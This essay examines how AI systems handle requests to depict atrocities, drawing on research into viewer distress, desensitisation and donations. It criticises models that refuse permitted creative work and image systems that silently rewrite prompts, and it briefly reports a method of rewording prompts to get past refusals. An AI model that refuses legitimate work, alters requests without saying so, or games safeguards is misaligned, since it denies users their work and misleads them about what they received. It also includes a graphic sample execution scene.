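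Later work has moved towards explaining refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to adjust a text model while it runs so that it refuses the same requests as before but adds reasons and constructive alternatives.

People seem to prefer partial answers over flat refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants judged 3,840 pairs of questions and answers. Answers that gave general information without actionable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, and the users' actual motives made almost no difference. Nine leading models rarely answered this way, and six reward models, which score answers during training, rated such answers less favorably than people did.

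These results probably apply to a pupil asking how a gas van worked, who can learn a great deal from a general answer. It is less clear that they apply to a novelist, who might be angrier at getting a summary instead of the scene they wanted than at a polite refusal.

### Request B, written three ways

The novelist wants a survivor's account of a village massacre. Assume that she has invented the village and everyone in it, and that the moment in question is the death of the narrator's brother. A refusal might read:

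> I can't write a scene of mass killing. I'd be glad to help with the history of the village, or with how your narrator speaks about that day years later.

An explicit version:

> They stood eleven men along the dairy wall, and Anton was fourth from the left. The sergeant walked down the line with a pistol. His first shot at Anton took off most of Anton's jaw but did not kill him. Anton sat down against the wall with his tongue still moving and tried to hold his face together, and his hands were red to the wrists. The sergeant had already gone past. He came back and shot him again above the ear. The shot left a spray low on the whitewash, at the height where a child might have drawn. Then the sergeant went on to the fifth man.

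And an indirect one:

> I saw them line up before my mother pushed my face into the straw. Eleven men stood along the dairy wall, with Anton fourth from the left. After that I counted one, two, three, four. Then I heard a noise I took for a calf, and boots coming back, and five. They went on at the old pace until twelve. In the morning my mother mixed lime and painted the dairy wall, only the one stretch, and only as high as her hip. She wouldn't let me carry the bucket. I was forty before I told anybody that I had counted twelve shots for eleven men.

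The model that refuses leaves the scene unwritten and offers help with everything in the book except the event the book is about. It also misapplies the rules, because OpenAI's exception for artistic contexts covers this request.

The explicit version makes clear what the sergeant did and how Anton died. But readers will mostly remember the jaw, and little of the narrator comes through, because a camera could have recorded everything she reports. It is also unclear how a child in hiding could see so much.

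In the indirect version, the narrator is present in every line, and readers have to work out from the numbers that there was a second shot. A hurried reader may therefore miss that Anton was the one shot twice. The whitewash is also neat enough that readers may admire it, which is a strange response to a murder. If the novel is about villagers who told each other for forty years that the men had died instantly, the novelist may need the explicit version at least once.

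A model can't tell which novel a novelist is writing. If she has asked for the injuries, the model should write them. If she hasn't, the indirect version is a sensible first draft, with a note that it doesn't show the wounds and that the model can add them. The answer changes if she names a real village, because the eleven men and the twelve shots then become false claims about real deaths.

### Where indirection fails

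Killers use indirect language too. Early in *Shoah*, two survivors describe how in 1944 the Germans made them dig up mass graves near Vilna with their bare hands and forbade them to say "death" or "victim". They had to call the corpses *Figuren*, meaning puppets. Crane gives another example, *Sonderbehandlung*, or "special treatment", which meant murder. A euphemism and a good indirect account may both leave out the body, but the good account still lets readers work out what happened. They can do so from twelve shots for eleven men, but not from "the men were dealt with".

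Sentimentality is harder to recognise because it looks like sympathy. Lanzmann complained that audiences cried at *Schindler's List* and that tears are a kind of joy, whereas people told him that *Shoah* made crying impossible. This is too severe as a general rule, since weeping doesn't misinform anyone, but his point about proportion is stronger. *Schindler's List* follows a man who saved about 1,300 Jews, and most Jews had no such rescuer, so a viewer who knew only this story would badly misjudge the odds. Spiegelman avoided sentimentality by drawing his father as a difficult old man, because he rejects the idea that suffering makes people better. A model asked for a moving story about a famine will easily produce a saintly grandmother and a neighbour who shares the last loaf. Some famine victims did have kind neighbours, but a story in which everyone has one is misleading.

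A calm picture can mislead without containing anything false. Zelizer warns that because an image of impending death doesn't show the death, viewers can deny it happened or argue over the details. After 11 September, pictures of the towers quickly replaced those of people falling from them. As quoted in The Nation's *As If*, she argues that the towers let viewers feel they were responsibly witnessing a horror without attending to its causes or impact. A caption can also make a picture seem calmer. In 1996 the *Philadelphia Inquirer* printed a photograph of a soldier standing over an unarmed man in a ditch, under a headline about a Liberian prisoner facing death. Angry readers cancelled their subscriptions. The few other papers that used the photograph put it on inside pages and presented the killing as a battle, under headlines such as "Battle Rages in Liberian Capital".

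Zelizer holds that news pictures should show the grisly details that news stories report. This is too strong for generated pictures, which have no real details to leave out, but it is a good reason not to assume that the milder picture is always the responsible one. A generated image of a quiet field used to illustrate a massacre needs a caption that states who killed whom.

The worst failure is silent substitution, in which a system changes a request and returns the result as if it were what the user had asked for. Many image systems make this easy because they rewrite the prompt before drawing anything. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* describes how DALL-E 3 translated every prompt into English, revised it, and returned the revised text to developers with the image. Google's Imagen also returned its revisions. xAI rewrites prompts too, but around March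 2026 it stopped returning the new wording, and the field that used to contain it now comes back empty.

When Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite prompts to get past refusals, it typically either added a reassuring context, such as an educational purpose, or replaced sensitive words with neutral ones. Replacing words is the dangerous method for depicting atrocity, because if "execution" becomes "gathering", the picture may show a gathering with no sign of the killing.

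OpenAI's image card explains that thinking mode transforms requests but doesn't mention telling the user. Someone who asks for violence and gets a landscape may notice the change, but a pupil who doesn't know what a deportation looked like will not, and may think the milder scene is historically accurate. User surveys would not catch the problem, because people have no reason to complain about omissions they don't know about.

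A model can tell users what it has left out, as OpenAI's text models have done. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5 declined to give the technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic mixture, listed what it was leaving out and offered other help. For a picture, one line of text would be enough, stating that the user asked for the shooting and that the image shows the wall the next morning. This openness does show people who want gore exactly where the limit is, but they would find it within a few attempts anyway.

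## Distress and desensitisation in people who see graphic harm

Whether a model should soften a scene depends partly on how graphic scenes affect the people who see them. Critics of violent pictures often make two claims together, though each needs its own evidence. The first is that the pictures hurt viewers, leaving them frightened or unable to forget what they saw. The second is that the pictures desensitise viewers, so that each body provokes less feeling than the last. A 2025 paper, *The Impact of Perceptual Adaptation and Real Exposure to Catastrophic Events*, treats these as competing accounts, since the first predicts a stronger reaction to the next picture and the second predicts a weaker one.

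### The Boston Marathon survey

In April 2013 two bombs at the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. Two to four weeks later, Holman, Garfin and Silver surveyed 4,675 adults for *Media's role in broadcasting acute stress following the Boston Marathon bombings* (2014): 846 in Boston, 941 in New York and 2,888 in the rest of the United States. The participants came from a standing panel recruited at random, so they resembled the population better than volunteers would have. They rated 30 symptoms of acute stress, such as feeling on edge, and estimated how many hours a day they had spent on coverage of the bombings in the week afterwards.

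The table shows how much higher people scored on a scale from 30 to 180 (average 43) and how much greater their odds were of meeting the criteria for high acute stress. The figures are adjusted for earlier mental health, previous disasters and demographic differences.

| Exposure | Extra points on the stress scale | Odds of high acute stress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2.9 hours of coverage a day | 2.6 | 1.2 times (not significant) |
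| 3 to 5.9 hours | 6.4 | 2.9 times |
| 6 hours or more | 15.9 | 9.6 times |
| Direct exposure to the bombings | 6.2 | 1.5 times (not significant) |

The first three rows compare against people who followed less than an hour and a half of coverage a day. The Conversation reported that media coverage was more stressful for some people than witnessing the bombs. That goes further than the data, because "direct exposure" mostly meant that someone close to the participant had been there. Only 1.15% of the sample, about 53 people, had been at or near the site themselves. The researchers added up hours across television, radio, print, websites and social media, so an hour spent scrolling through a phone in front of the television counted as two, and the highest total was 33 hours a day. Most people coped well, since only 4.5% of the sample met the criteria for high acute stress.

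Hours of coverage are also a poor measure of gore, because an hour of studio discussion counts the same as an hour of bloody footage. In a follow-up, *Media Exposure to Collective Trauma, Mental Health, and Functioning* (2020), the same three researchers and a colleague surveyed 3,598 of the participants again six months after the bombings. People who had more often seen bloody images reported more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, more fear of terrorism and more difficulty functioning. In their review of this research, *It matters what you see*, Holman, Garfin and Silver (2024) add that the link remained after they adjusted for hours of coverage.

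The effects also seem to carry over from one event to the next. Thompson, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Media exposure to mass violence events can fuel a cycle of distress*, surveyed the Boston panel four times over three years, ending just after a gunman killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016. They analysed the 4,165 people who answered at least twice. Those who had followed more coverage of Boston had more symptoms six months later. People with more symptoms worried more about the future two years after the bombing, and those who worried more then followed more coverage of Orlando and felt more acute stress about it. Dana Rose Garfin, describing a related study for the US National Science Foundation, said that people who had followed more earlier disasters through the media reacted more strongly to later ones, which is the opposite of desensitisation.

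### What the surveys cannot settle

Distress may lead people to seek out coverage, rather than the other way round. Holman and colleagues think it most likely that each increases the other. To isolate the effect of coverage, they tried using data the panel company had collected before the bombings, including doctors' diagnoses of anxiety or depression and how much television people usually watched. Adjusting for both made little difference to the link between coverage and stress. Stress also rose with hours of coverage at much the same rate whether or not participants had a direct connection to the bombings.

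These checks make it unlikely that the whole pattern comes from people who were already ill or who always have the television on, but they leave other explanations open. The company had no earlier health record for 28% of the sample, so the researchers filled the gaps with data from similar people. A diagnosis is also a crude measure of temperament. Someone who worries a great deal but has never seen a doctor about it might follow more coverage and report more symptoms in every survey, which could produce much of the chain that Thompson and colleagues found. *Media Exposure and Post-traumatic Stress Symptoms*, a French study of the 2015 Paris attacks, had even more limited data, from a single survey with no record of earlier viewing habits.

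Experiments can show whether graphic footage causes distress, at least over short periods. For her doctoral thesis, *The Role of Graphic Sounds and Images of a Mass Violence Event*, Redmond (2019) randomly assigned 321 students to watch or hear one of four compilations of news about mass violence: graphic video with sound, graphic video alone, graphic sound alone, or people talking about the events. Seeing the graphic footage worsened students' scores on measures that included distress, fear and mood. An earlier version with 112 students was too small to detect differences between the four groups. Whether these effects last for months is still a question for surveys, because experimenters cannot show people graphic footage for six hours a day.

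Redmond also found, in the Boston data, that watching video with sound predicted symptoms 18 months later. This matters for newer video models, which can generate screams along with pictures.

The tone of news coverage can also affect people. Wormwood, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Psychological impact of mass violence depends on affective tone of media content*, brought 91 people from the Boston area to a laboratory three times around the first anniversary of the Boston Marathon bombings. They used software to score the emotional tone of marathon coverage in the outlets participants read. When recent coverage contained more negative words, participants reported more distress, blinked harder at sudden noises and were worse at telling an armed man from an unarmed one. The tone of coverage changed around the anniversary, so the anniversary itself may explain some of these results. Wormwood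 and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which people saw images of a terrorist attack with either a grim headline, such as "Not Since 9/11", or a hopeful one, such as "Boston Strong". The grim headlines made them worse at recognising threats, so a caption written by a model may change how people react to an existing picture.

### Whether repetition dulls people

Feelings about a picture fade when people see it repeatedly in a single sitting. Yartsev, John and Ayduk (2025), in *Letting Go of the Negative, Holding on to the Positive*, had 104 people rate a set of photographs, then showed each person the two they had found most unpleasant and the two they had found most pleasant. Each picture appeared ten times for five seconds, and people rated their feelings after every showing. Reactions to the unpleasant pictures faded more slowly than reactions to the pleasant ones, and the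 difference was greater in anxious people. A second experiment with 211 people and a fixed set of pictures gave the same result.

Therapists rely on this kind of fading when they treat phobias. Holman and colleagues point out that a standard treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder has patients revisit the memory repeatedly. Those patients have already developed the disorder and work with a therapist, which is very different from a stranger replaying a video the day after an attack.

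People rarely encounter an atrocity by seeing the same photograph ten times. *Repeated Exposure to Media Violence Is Associated with Diminished Response* describes a study closer to ordinary viewing, in which 14 people had their brains scanned while they watched a series of shootings, stabbings and assaults from commercial films. The response in one brain network weakened with repetition. Fourteen people are too few to establish much, and a weaker brain response to a film does not mean less concern for a real victim.

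The claim that violent entertainment makes people care less about real suffering comes mostly from research on video games. Psychologists Nicholas Carnagey, Craig Anderson and Brad Bushman ran the best-known experiment in 2007. Students played a violent or non-violent game for 20 minutes, then watched ten minutes of footage of real violence. Those who had played the violent game showed less physical arousal. *Desensitized gamers* describes the model these researchers proposed, in which repeated violence in games weakens a person's natural aversion to pain and distress, which could make them more aggressive and less helpful.

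Critics objected that researchers who measure people minutes after a game cannot tell a passing state from a lasting change. Lengersdorff, Wagner and colleagues addressed this objection in *Neuroimaging and behavioral evidence that violent video games exert no negative effect* (2023). They had 89 men with little or no experience of violent games play *Grand Theft Auto V* over two weeks. One group had to kill as many characters as possible, and each man killed 2,845 on average. The other group played a version with the violence removed and photographed the characters instead. Before and after the two weeks, the researchers scanned all the men's brains while the men watched another person receive painful electric shocks and looked at violent pictures.

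The men who had killed thousands of characters in the game found violent pictures just as unpleasant as the others did. Lengersdorff and colleagues calculated how much more likely their data were if the game had not dulled the men's reactions than if it had. The ratio was about 6.6 for the ratings of violent pictures, 7.7 for the men's own discomfort at another person's pain, and 3.1 for their estimates of how much it hurt. The brain scans also favoured no dulling, but that evidence was weaker.

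This is good evidence against the idea that a short spell of violent play numbs people, but much weaker evidence about long habits. Roy and Coll (2024), in *Exploring the impact of violence in video games*, note that the men played for seven hours in total, whereas regular gamers average about 16 hours a week for years. *Kill the Enemy*, a 2025 review focused on children, describes the evidence on desensitisation as mixed. *Habitual violent media exposure does not bias facial emotional processing*, another 2025 study, reports the result given in its title.

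Researchers have also looked for desensitisation outside the laboratory, in what people write. Stevens, Oh and Taylor (2021), in *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter*, collected 1,465 tweets that linked to news about the pandemic in 2020. Once the US death toll had passed about 133,000, the odds that a tweet contained any anxious words were less than half what they had been at the start. Stevens and colleagues interpret this as desensitisation, but they found no statistically significant evidence that frightening articles became less likely to prompt anxious tweets as deaths rose. People may have become numb, or they may have learned more about the disease or grown tired of saying they were worried. Sympathy can also weaken as the number of victims grows, even without repeated exposure.

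### People who look at violence for a living

Police staff, content moderators and journalists see far more graphic material than any experimenter could show to volunteers. Police staff interviewed for *Understanding and supporting law enforcement professionals working with distressing material* said that the material distressed them at first and that the distress faded with repetition. One investigator had felt sick and lightheaded at first, and a few weeks later said, "I would happily eat sandwiches while doing it." Strong reactions returned only when staff saw a new kind of content. Two were uneasy about becoming desensitised and wondered whether it was good for them.

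*Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports that content moderators judge roughly 700 to 2,000 difficult cases a day. It also reports anxiety, depression and symptoms of post-traumatic stress among them, including intrusive memories of the images. In a study published in 2014, the psychiatrist Anthony Feinstein and colleagues surveyed 116 journalists who worked with violent footage sent in by the public. They found that how often the journalists saw such footage predicted their distress better than how long they spent on it each time.

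The same person can therefore be both desensitised and distressed. An investigator may feel nothing while viewing an image at work and still have it come back to him at home, so feeling calm while looking is not good evidence of being unharmed. The surveys and interviews may also understate the harm, because these workers chose the job and those who could not bear it may have left before anyone interviewed them.

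### Susan Sontag changes her mind

The American essayist Susan Sontag did much to popularise the idea that pictures of suffering dull people's response to it. In *On Photography* (1977) she described finding photographs of Bergen-Belsen and Dachau in a bookshop in 1945, when she was twelve, and feeling that something in her had broken. But she argued that the shock of such pictures wears off as people see more of them. "Images anesthetize," she wrote, and she thought decades of concerned photography had done at least as much to deaden conscience as to arouse it.

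In *Regarding the Pain of Others* (2003), Susan Sontag reconsidered her earlier view that repeated exposure to photographs of suffering dulls sympathy, writing, "I'm not so sure now." She asked what evidence there was that photographs lose their force, and pointed out that pictures of the Crucifixion do not become banal to people who really believe. She now thought that passivity dulled feeling more than the number of pictures did, because compassion withers when people see no way to act on it. She also called it provincial to treat everyone as a spectator, since many people live with the violence that others see on a screen.

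Journalists and aid workers came to use "compassion fatigue" for the public's supposed exhaustion. In a 1999 book, the journalism scholar Susan Moeller blamed it on formulaic coverage that moves from one crisis to the next. David Campbell, who writes on photography and politics, later called compassion fatigue a myth, arguing that people repeat the claim without evidence and that the term originally described carers worn out by caring too much.

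The research supports Sontag's later view better than her earlier one. People do react less strongly to a single picture when they see it repeatedly, but the Boston studies found that people with more past exposure reacted more strongly to the next attack. Those studies measured viewers' stress and fear, though, and Sontag was writing about sympathy. Someone can grow more afraid for herself while caring less about the victims, and a stress questionnaire would not detect that loss of sympathy.

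### Real, staged and generated

Most experiments on media violence use fictional material. In their 2024 review, Holman and colleagues consider this a serious weakness, because viewers who know that a scene is fake can calm themselves by attending to how well it was made. They describe an experiment in which some students saw bloody pictures that the researchers said were real, while others saw the same pictures with false Hollywood copyright notices. Men who believed the pictures were fake rated them as less negative than men who believed they were real, while women rated both versions as equally negative. The sample was small, and rating a picture as negative is not the same as being distressed by it.

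Lengersdorff and colleagues also showed their participants photographs of real violence and violent scenes from games. They estimated that the men found the real violence about 25 points more unpleasant on a 100-point scale. Because the game scenes also looked like a game, this comparison can't separate the effect of knowing the violence was real from the effect of how the pictures looked. A photorealistic generator removes the difference in appearance, leaving viewers only the label to tell them whether the violence is real.

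Labelling an unpleasant image as AI-generated may not do much to reduce its emotional effect. In a 2023 experiment, Anna Eiserbeck and colleagues in Berlin recorded the brain activity of 30 people as they looked at real photographs of faces, some of which the researchers had described as AI-generated. Smiles that people believed to be generated seemed less positive and produced weaker early brain responses, but angry faces had the same effect whether or not people believed they were generated. However, faces are much milder than wounds, and the experiment included no images that were actually generated. Holman and colleagues wrote in their 2024 review that it was still an open question whether people respond to generated violence as they do to real violence.

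The answer matters for the history teacher's class because her pupils might find a generated picture of Sobibor as distressing as a photograph, yet learn nothing about the camp from it.

### Warnings and blurred screens

Holman and colleagues recommended in 2014 that news outlets warn viewers before showing distressing images, though their survey did not test warnings. Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet combined the results of 12 studies of trigger warnings in a 2023 meta-analysis. Warnings made people more anxious beforehand and did not make the material less upsetting. People did not reliably use warnings to avoid the material, and in some circumstances a warning made them more likely to look at it.

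Click-through warning screens have a similar weakness. Bridgland and colleagues tested the kind that Instagram uses and found that most people chose to uncover the picture. People with more symptoms of mental illness were no more likely to leave it hidden. Warnings are still worth using because they give people a choice, but they shouldn't count as protection for those who go on to look.

Changing the picture works a little better, though the results are uneven. Lewitzka and colleagues review three earlier tests. In one, filters such as one that gave surgical photographs a painted look made them less repulsive, but the same people saw both versions and may have guessed what the researchers wanted. In another, people acting as moderators who could adjust the blur with a slider ended the task in a better mood than those who saw unblurred images, but those given a fixed blur did not. In the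 third, real moderators saw normal pictures for two weeks, then either grey or blurred ones for two weeks. Grey pictures improved their positive mood, while blurred ones made it worse because they were frustrating to work with. Neither changed their negative mood, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest effect.

Lewitzka and colleagues also explain how blurring could backfire. A viewer may fill in what is missing and take a blurred figure asleep on the ground for a corpse, or a grey puddle for blood. People sometimes come to treat imagined events as real, and a detail they have worked to imagine may be more likely to return later. Readers of an indirect description also have to imagine what is left out, so the twelve shots for eleven men could stay with them longer than the wound would have. A developer who wants to spare users distress would have to test whether an indirect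 version is gentler.

### What carries over to a request

Almost all of this evidence concerns real events that people saw in the news, often without warning and for hours at a time, and that made them afraid of the next attack. The novelist who reads an explicit account of Anton's death chose the subject, knows that nobody died and can stop reading at any point. The account may upset her, but nothing in the Boston surveys suggests that one fictional paragraph leaves lasting symptoms. Protecting an adult from her own request is a weak reason to refuse it, and a worse one than protecting people who never asked to see the result.

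People who ask for graphic material may still be distressed by it. About a quarter of a national American sample watched at least part of an Islamic State beheading video, and Redmond and colleagues found that people who had suffered violence or feared terrorism were more likely to watch. A user who keeps asking for depictions of executions may therefore be frightened rather than cruel, in which case a suspicious reply would be unwarranted.

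Users also control a generated picture less than they might expect. Someone who types "a field hospital in 1916" has agreed to the subject but not to any particular wound. Starting with a restrained draft, as with the novelist's massacre scene, lets the user decide how graphic the result should be. The slider experiment gives this some support, since moderators benefited from controlling the blur and not from the blur alone. Before a very explicit picture, a one-line description gives the user a last chance to decline.

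Generative models may differ most from newspapers in repetition, because news organisations eventually run out of new pictures of an event, whereas a model can produce another whenever somebody asks. The police staff grew used to familiar material but reacted strongly again to anything new, so a long run of new images might keep distressing a user instead of dulling their reaction. Nobody has shown this with generated images, but the possibility is a reason for developers to look at whole sessions as well as single requests. The number of requests is a poor guide by itself, because a novelist may revise one death scene forty times. A chat model has more reason to ask how a user is doing if they request forty different deaths at three in the morning with no story connecting them. A user who is alone has no teacher or therapist to notice their distress, and an image tool that returns only pictures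 cannot ask about it.

The evidence is thinnest for children, since the Boston sample consisted of adults and Redmond's experiments used university students. Holman and colleagues cite a study of schoolchildren in London who saw the attacks of 11 September 2001 only on television and still reported intrusive images and poor functioning six months later, but that study has the same difficulty establishing cause as the others. Researchers can't ethically settle the matter by showing children graphic footage, so stricter defaults for younger users, like those OpenAI already applies to teenagers, will have to rest on caution. Another reason for such defaults is that a ten-year-old who asks to see a massacre after a history lesson may have no idea what the picture will contain, while an adult would have some. Her request is therefore much weaker evidence of what she is willing to see.

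## Whether images of suffering move people to act

Distressing viewers with graphic pictures might be justified if the pictures made them care about the victims and do something to help. Editors, campaigners and governments all use this argument for showing harm in full. Researchers can test whether the pictures have this effect by counting donations and surveying opinions. A change of this kind in giving, political opinion or action is called mobilisation.

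### The photograph of Alan Kurdi

Alan Kurdi, whose picture Bild printed and Libération left out, was three years old when he drowned in September 2015 as his family tried to reach the Greek island of Kos from Turkey. On social media, more than 20 million people saw a photograph of his body lying face down on a beach, and on 3 September it was on front pages around the world. By then the war in Syria had killed at least 250,000 people, and monitoring groups had been publishing the rising total for years.

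The Swedish Red Cross had opened a fund for Syrian refugees on 4 August, so its records cover the weeks before and after the photograph. Average daily donations rose from 34,284 kronor in the week before to 1,908,437 in the week after, about 55 times as much, and the number of daily gifts rose more than a hundredfold. These averages leave out single gifts of more than a million kronor. The daily average fell to 404,626 kronor in the second week and 57,990 by the sixth, which was not significantly different from the level before the photograph.

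Other charities benefited too. EBA (2016), a committee that evaluates Swedish foreign aid, reports that the Red Cross and Save the Children each received two million kronor on a single day. The number of people signing up to give to the Red Cross every month rose from 106 in August to 1,061 in September, and almost none of them had cancelled by the following January.

In Canada the photograph made refugees a major issue in that autumn's federal election, and the country resettled some 40,000 Syrians over the next two years, according to *(De)constructing Refugee Vulnerability*. Canadians can sponsor refugees privately, and 83% of the sponsors in one survey said Kurdi's death had influenced them. But they were recalling a decision they had already made, and the survey left out people who saw the photograph and did nothing. *When neoliberals become activists* cites research showing that people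 who tweeted about Kurdi's death tended to express solidarity with refugees ten weeks later, though many were probably sympathetic beforehand.

A 55-fold rise within days is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but its cause is much harder to identify. The photograph shows a dead child, but no blood or wound. Newspapers also printed his name, his age and his family's story, refugees were suddenly the main news, and the Red Cross already had a fund accepting donations. Nobody can tell from the fund's records how much each of these contributed.

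The photograph is also famous partly because it had an effect. News organisations published other touching pictures of refugee children in the following year, and little changed. Ye, Heldmann and colleagues (2020), in *Brain imaging evidence for why we are numbed by numbers*, contrast the 55-fold rise with the much smaller response when 700 refugees drowned on a single day in May 2016. Anyone who judges the power of such pictures by the famous ones will therefore overestimate it.

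### Psychic numbing and the identifiable victim

Psychologists call it psychic numbing when concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. For example, people tend to give less to save one person's life when she is one of 88 in danger than when she is the only one, even though the donation would save her in either case. In a more extreme version, which some researchers call compassion fade, total concern shrinks as the number of victims rises.

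The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to a particular person, with a name and a face, than to anonymous or statistical victims. The usual explanation is that people can picture one person more clearly than a crowd and pay attention to her, and that the resulting feeling leads them to give.

Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, tested whether concern starts to fall as soon as there is a second victim. They showed 208 students at a Swedish university a photograph and description of a hungry seven-year-old girl, a nine-year-old boy, or both children. When asked how much of 70 kronor they would give, the students offered an average of 37.7 kronor for one child and 26.3 for the two together.

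The researchers then repeated the experiment with real money. Another 168 students earned 70 kronor in coins for an unrelated survey and could put any of it in an envelope for Save the Children. Their gifts averaged 24.5 kronor for one child and 21.5 for two. By a rough calculation from the published test statistics, the gap was about 0.86 standard deviations for imaginary gifts and 0.26 for real ones. The gap for real gifts is statistically significant only with a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the direction the researchers predicted.

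Västfjäll's explanation matters for graphic pictures because it depends on pleasant feelings. Students felt better about giving to one child than to two, and this difference statistically accounted for the difference in their gifts. In a further experiment with 107 students, the muscle that pulls the cheek back in a smile was more active when students looked at one child than at two. If people give because helping feels good, a picture that mainly horrifies them has no obvious advantage. Västfjäll and colleagues also found that describing several children as a single unit reversed the decline in giving.

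Ye and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the brain by scanning 21 people as they listened to short news stories, some horrific and some neutral. A region at the front of the brain that helps people take another person's perspective responded more strongly to stories about one person than to stories about many, whether the stories were horrific or neutral. The listeners had no chance to help anyone, so the scans show only how they processed the stories.

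### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

The best-known test of the identifiable victim effect is a 2007 paper by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, in which people gave more in response to an appeal about a girl named Rokia than to one with statistics about millions of hungry people. Hart, Lane and Chinn point out in *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) that the appeals also differed in other ways. Rokia's included a photograph, a story and an explanation of how the money would help her, none of which were in the bulleted statistical appeal.

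Hart and colleagues gave 1,085 Americans appeals about hunger in Kenya that were worded identically except that they named either Rokia or "girls across the East African country of Kenya". Each version came with a photograph of a child, a map or no picture. Neither the number of victims nor the picture significantly affected people's feelings, how much they offered to give, their support for government aid or their willingness to volunteer. In an earlier experiment, the researchers asked 924 people to help poor single mothers. It made no significant difference whether the appeal featured one woman, five women, statistics about millions, or one woman alongside the statistics.

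These experiments are limited because participants were deciding how much of a $50 prize they would donate if they won it, which is easier than giving away money they already have. The samples were also too small to detect very small effects reliably. Hart and colleagues calculated that each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one, but an earlier meta-analysis of 41 studies had found an average effect of 0.05.

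Later results were no better for the theory. FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt to repeat the 2007 experiment, in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*, and records it as a failure. Maximilian Maier and colleagues published that attempt in 2024. The type of appeal explained none of the variation in giving, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was only 0.3%. When Maier's team corrected the meta-analysis for journals' preference for positive results, the average effect fell from 0.05 to 0.002.

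Another group repeated a 2005 experiment by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, who had found that people offered more for one identified sick child than for a group of eight. In the original, the combination of being single and identified accounted for about 6% of the variation in offers. In the new version, with 1,835 Americans, it accounted for about 0.1%. People in the new version could offer at most $5 of imaginary earnings, and many offered all of it, which may have hidden differences. The test could still detect a difference, though, since people offered about a quarter of a standard deviation less for children described as Russian than for children described as American.

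So a name and a photograph of one child don't reliably increase donations, at least when strangers read a charity appeal online. This need not contradict the Swedish figures, because hundreds of thousands of people may respond to a picture that everyone is discussing during a political crisis, even if the same kind of picture has no effect in a survey. In that case, the crisis and the discussion would matter as much as the picture, and a campaigner can't create them by asking a model for a more upsetting image.

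### Moral anger and support for war

People who see images of an atrocity may want a government to act, even if they give no money themselves. Holman and colleagues describe an experiment by Matthew Grizzard and others (2017) in which students watched scenes of Islamic State fighters carrying out a mass execution of Iraqis. The researchers measured anger, disgust and moral sensitivity, and argued that graphic news can increase all three and make people want their government to intervene. This is one of the few experiments to use real graphic footage, but it relied on a fairly small group of student volunteers. Wanting a government to stop the killers also differs from wanting to feed or house the survivors.

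The most detailed recent experiments concern Americans' views of other countries' wars. In *How civilian casualty information shapes support for US involvement*, Kraitzman, Etienne and Albarracin (2024) first surveyed a national panel of about 2,000 adults six times between July 2022 and September 2023. On average, 21% said that civilian casualties were what they heard about most in news of the war in Ukraine. These people were more likely than others to see the war as a fight for democracy and, in the next survey, to approve of US support. Since people who care about Ukraine may seek out such news, the researchers then ran experiments in which they chose what participants read, the first three of which were about Ukraine.

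| Participants | What the two groups read | Rise in support for US aid, on a scale of 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200, half Democrats and half Republicans | An article with pictures that either reported civilian casualties or described the war in general terms | 0.24 |
| 800, nationally representative | The same articles | 0.18 |
| 800, balanced by party and sex | Text alone, reporting over 100,000 casualties among either civilians or soldiers | 0.22, for civilians compared with soldiers |

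These shifts are small. In the first experiment, Republicans scored 0.57 points lower than Democrats, and a fact sheet describing Ukraine as similar to the United States raised support by 0.40, more than the casualties did. Still, the effect appeared three times and among supporters of both parties. The researchers argue that it works through empathy. But in the experiment that first tested this, they asked about empathy after policy, so they could only compare statistical models of whether empathy or policy support came first.

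In the fourth experiment, 300 people compared ten pairs of invented wars, each between a US ally and a US adversary, and said which ally deserved more American support. Raising the ally's civilian casualties from zero to 100,000 increased the probability of support by about 40 percentage points. Concrete figures for a recent attack, such as the number killed in the shelling of a residential area, increased it by about 20 points, and damage to civilian buildings and infrastructure increased it by about 10. Civilian casualties on the adversary's side made no significant difference.

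The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Coverage of Civilian Casualties in Allied Countries Boosts Support for U.S. Involvement* summarises this result by saying that such information has no influence when the victims do not belong to an ally. That is true of the question the researchers asked, but they asked only about helping the ally, not about sending food or doctors to the other side. The result also means, more troublingly, that people who learned that an ally had killed thousands of civilians were about as willing to support it as people who learned that it had killed a few hundred.

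Being moved to act can therefore mean supporting war as well as relief. The aid in these experiments included weapons, intelligence and American troops. News of civilian deaths had the greatest effect on support for sharing intelligence and sending weapons among Republicans, and on support for sending troops among Democrats. Some people will think these were the right responses to the invasion of Ukraine, since weapons can protect civilians. But a voter cannot learn from a picture of a dead child whether sending troops would save other children or get more of them killed.

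The same deaths can push opinion in opposite directions depending on who caused them. Kraitzman and colleagues cite earlier research showing that when American forces are fighting, foreign civilian casualties provoke an outcry and calls to withdraw. According to Holman and colleagues, leaders of both Hamas and the Israeli military have acknowledged sharing graphic images to win public support and embolden their own fighters. After the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023, the Israeli government made a film of the killings and screened it for its own parliament, American politicians and a Hollywood audience.

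### Whether newer work answers the sceptics

In their 2024 review, Holman and colleagues wrote that there was "no rigorous empirical evidence" that seeing graphic images motivates people to help others. They suggested that if such images prevented violence, the many circulating on social media would have reduced it by now. This second argument is weak because nobody knows how much violence there would have been without the images. They also give a counterexample, crediting the video of a police officer murdering George Floyd in Minneapolis in 2020 with helping to hold the officers responsible and inspiring police reforms across the United States. That video had its effect partly because it was evidence of what the officers did, which no generated video could be.

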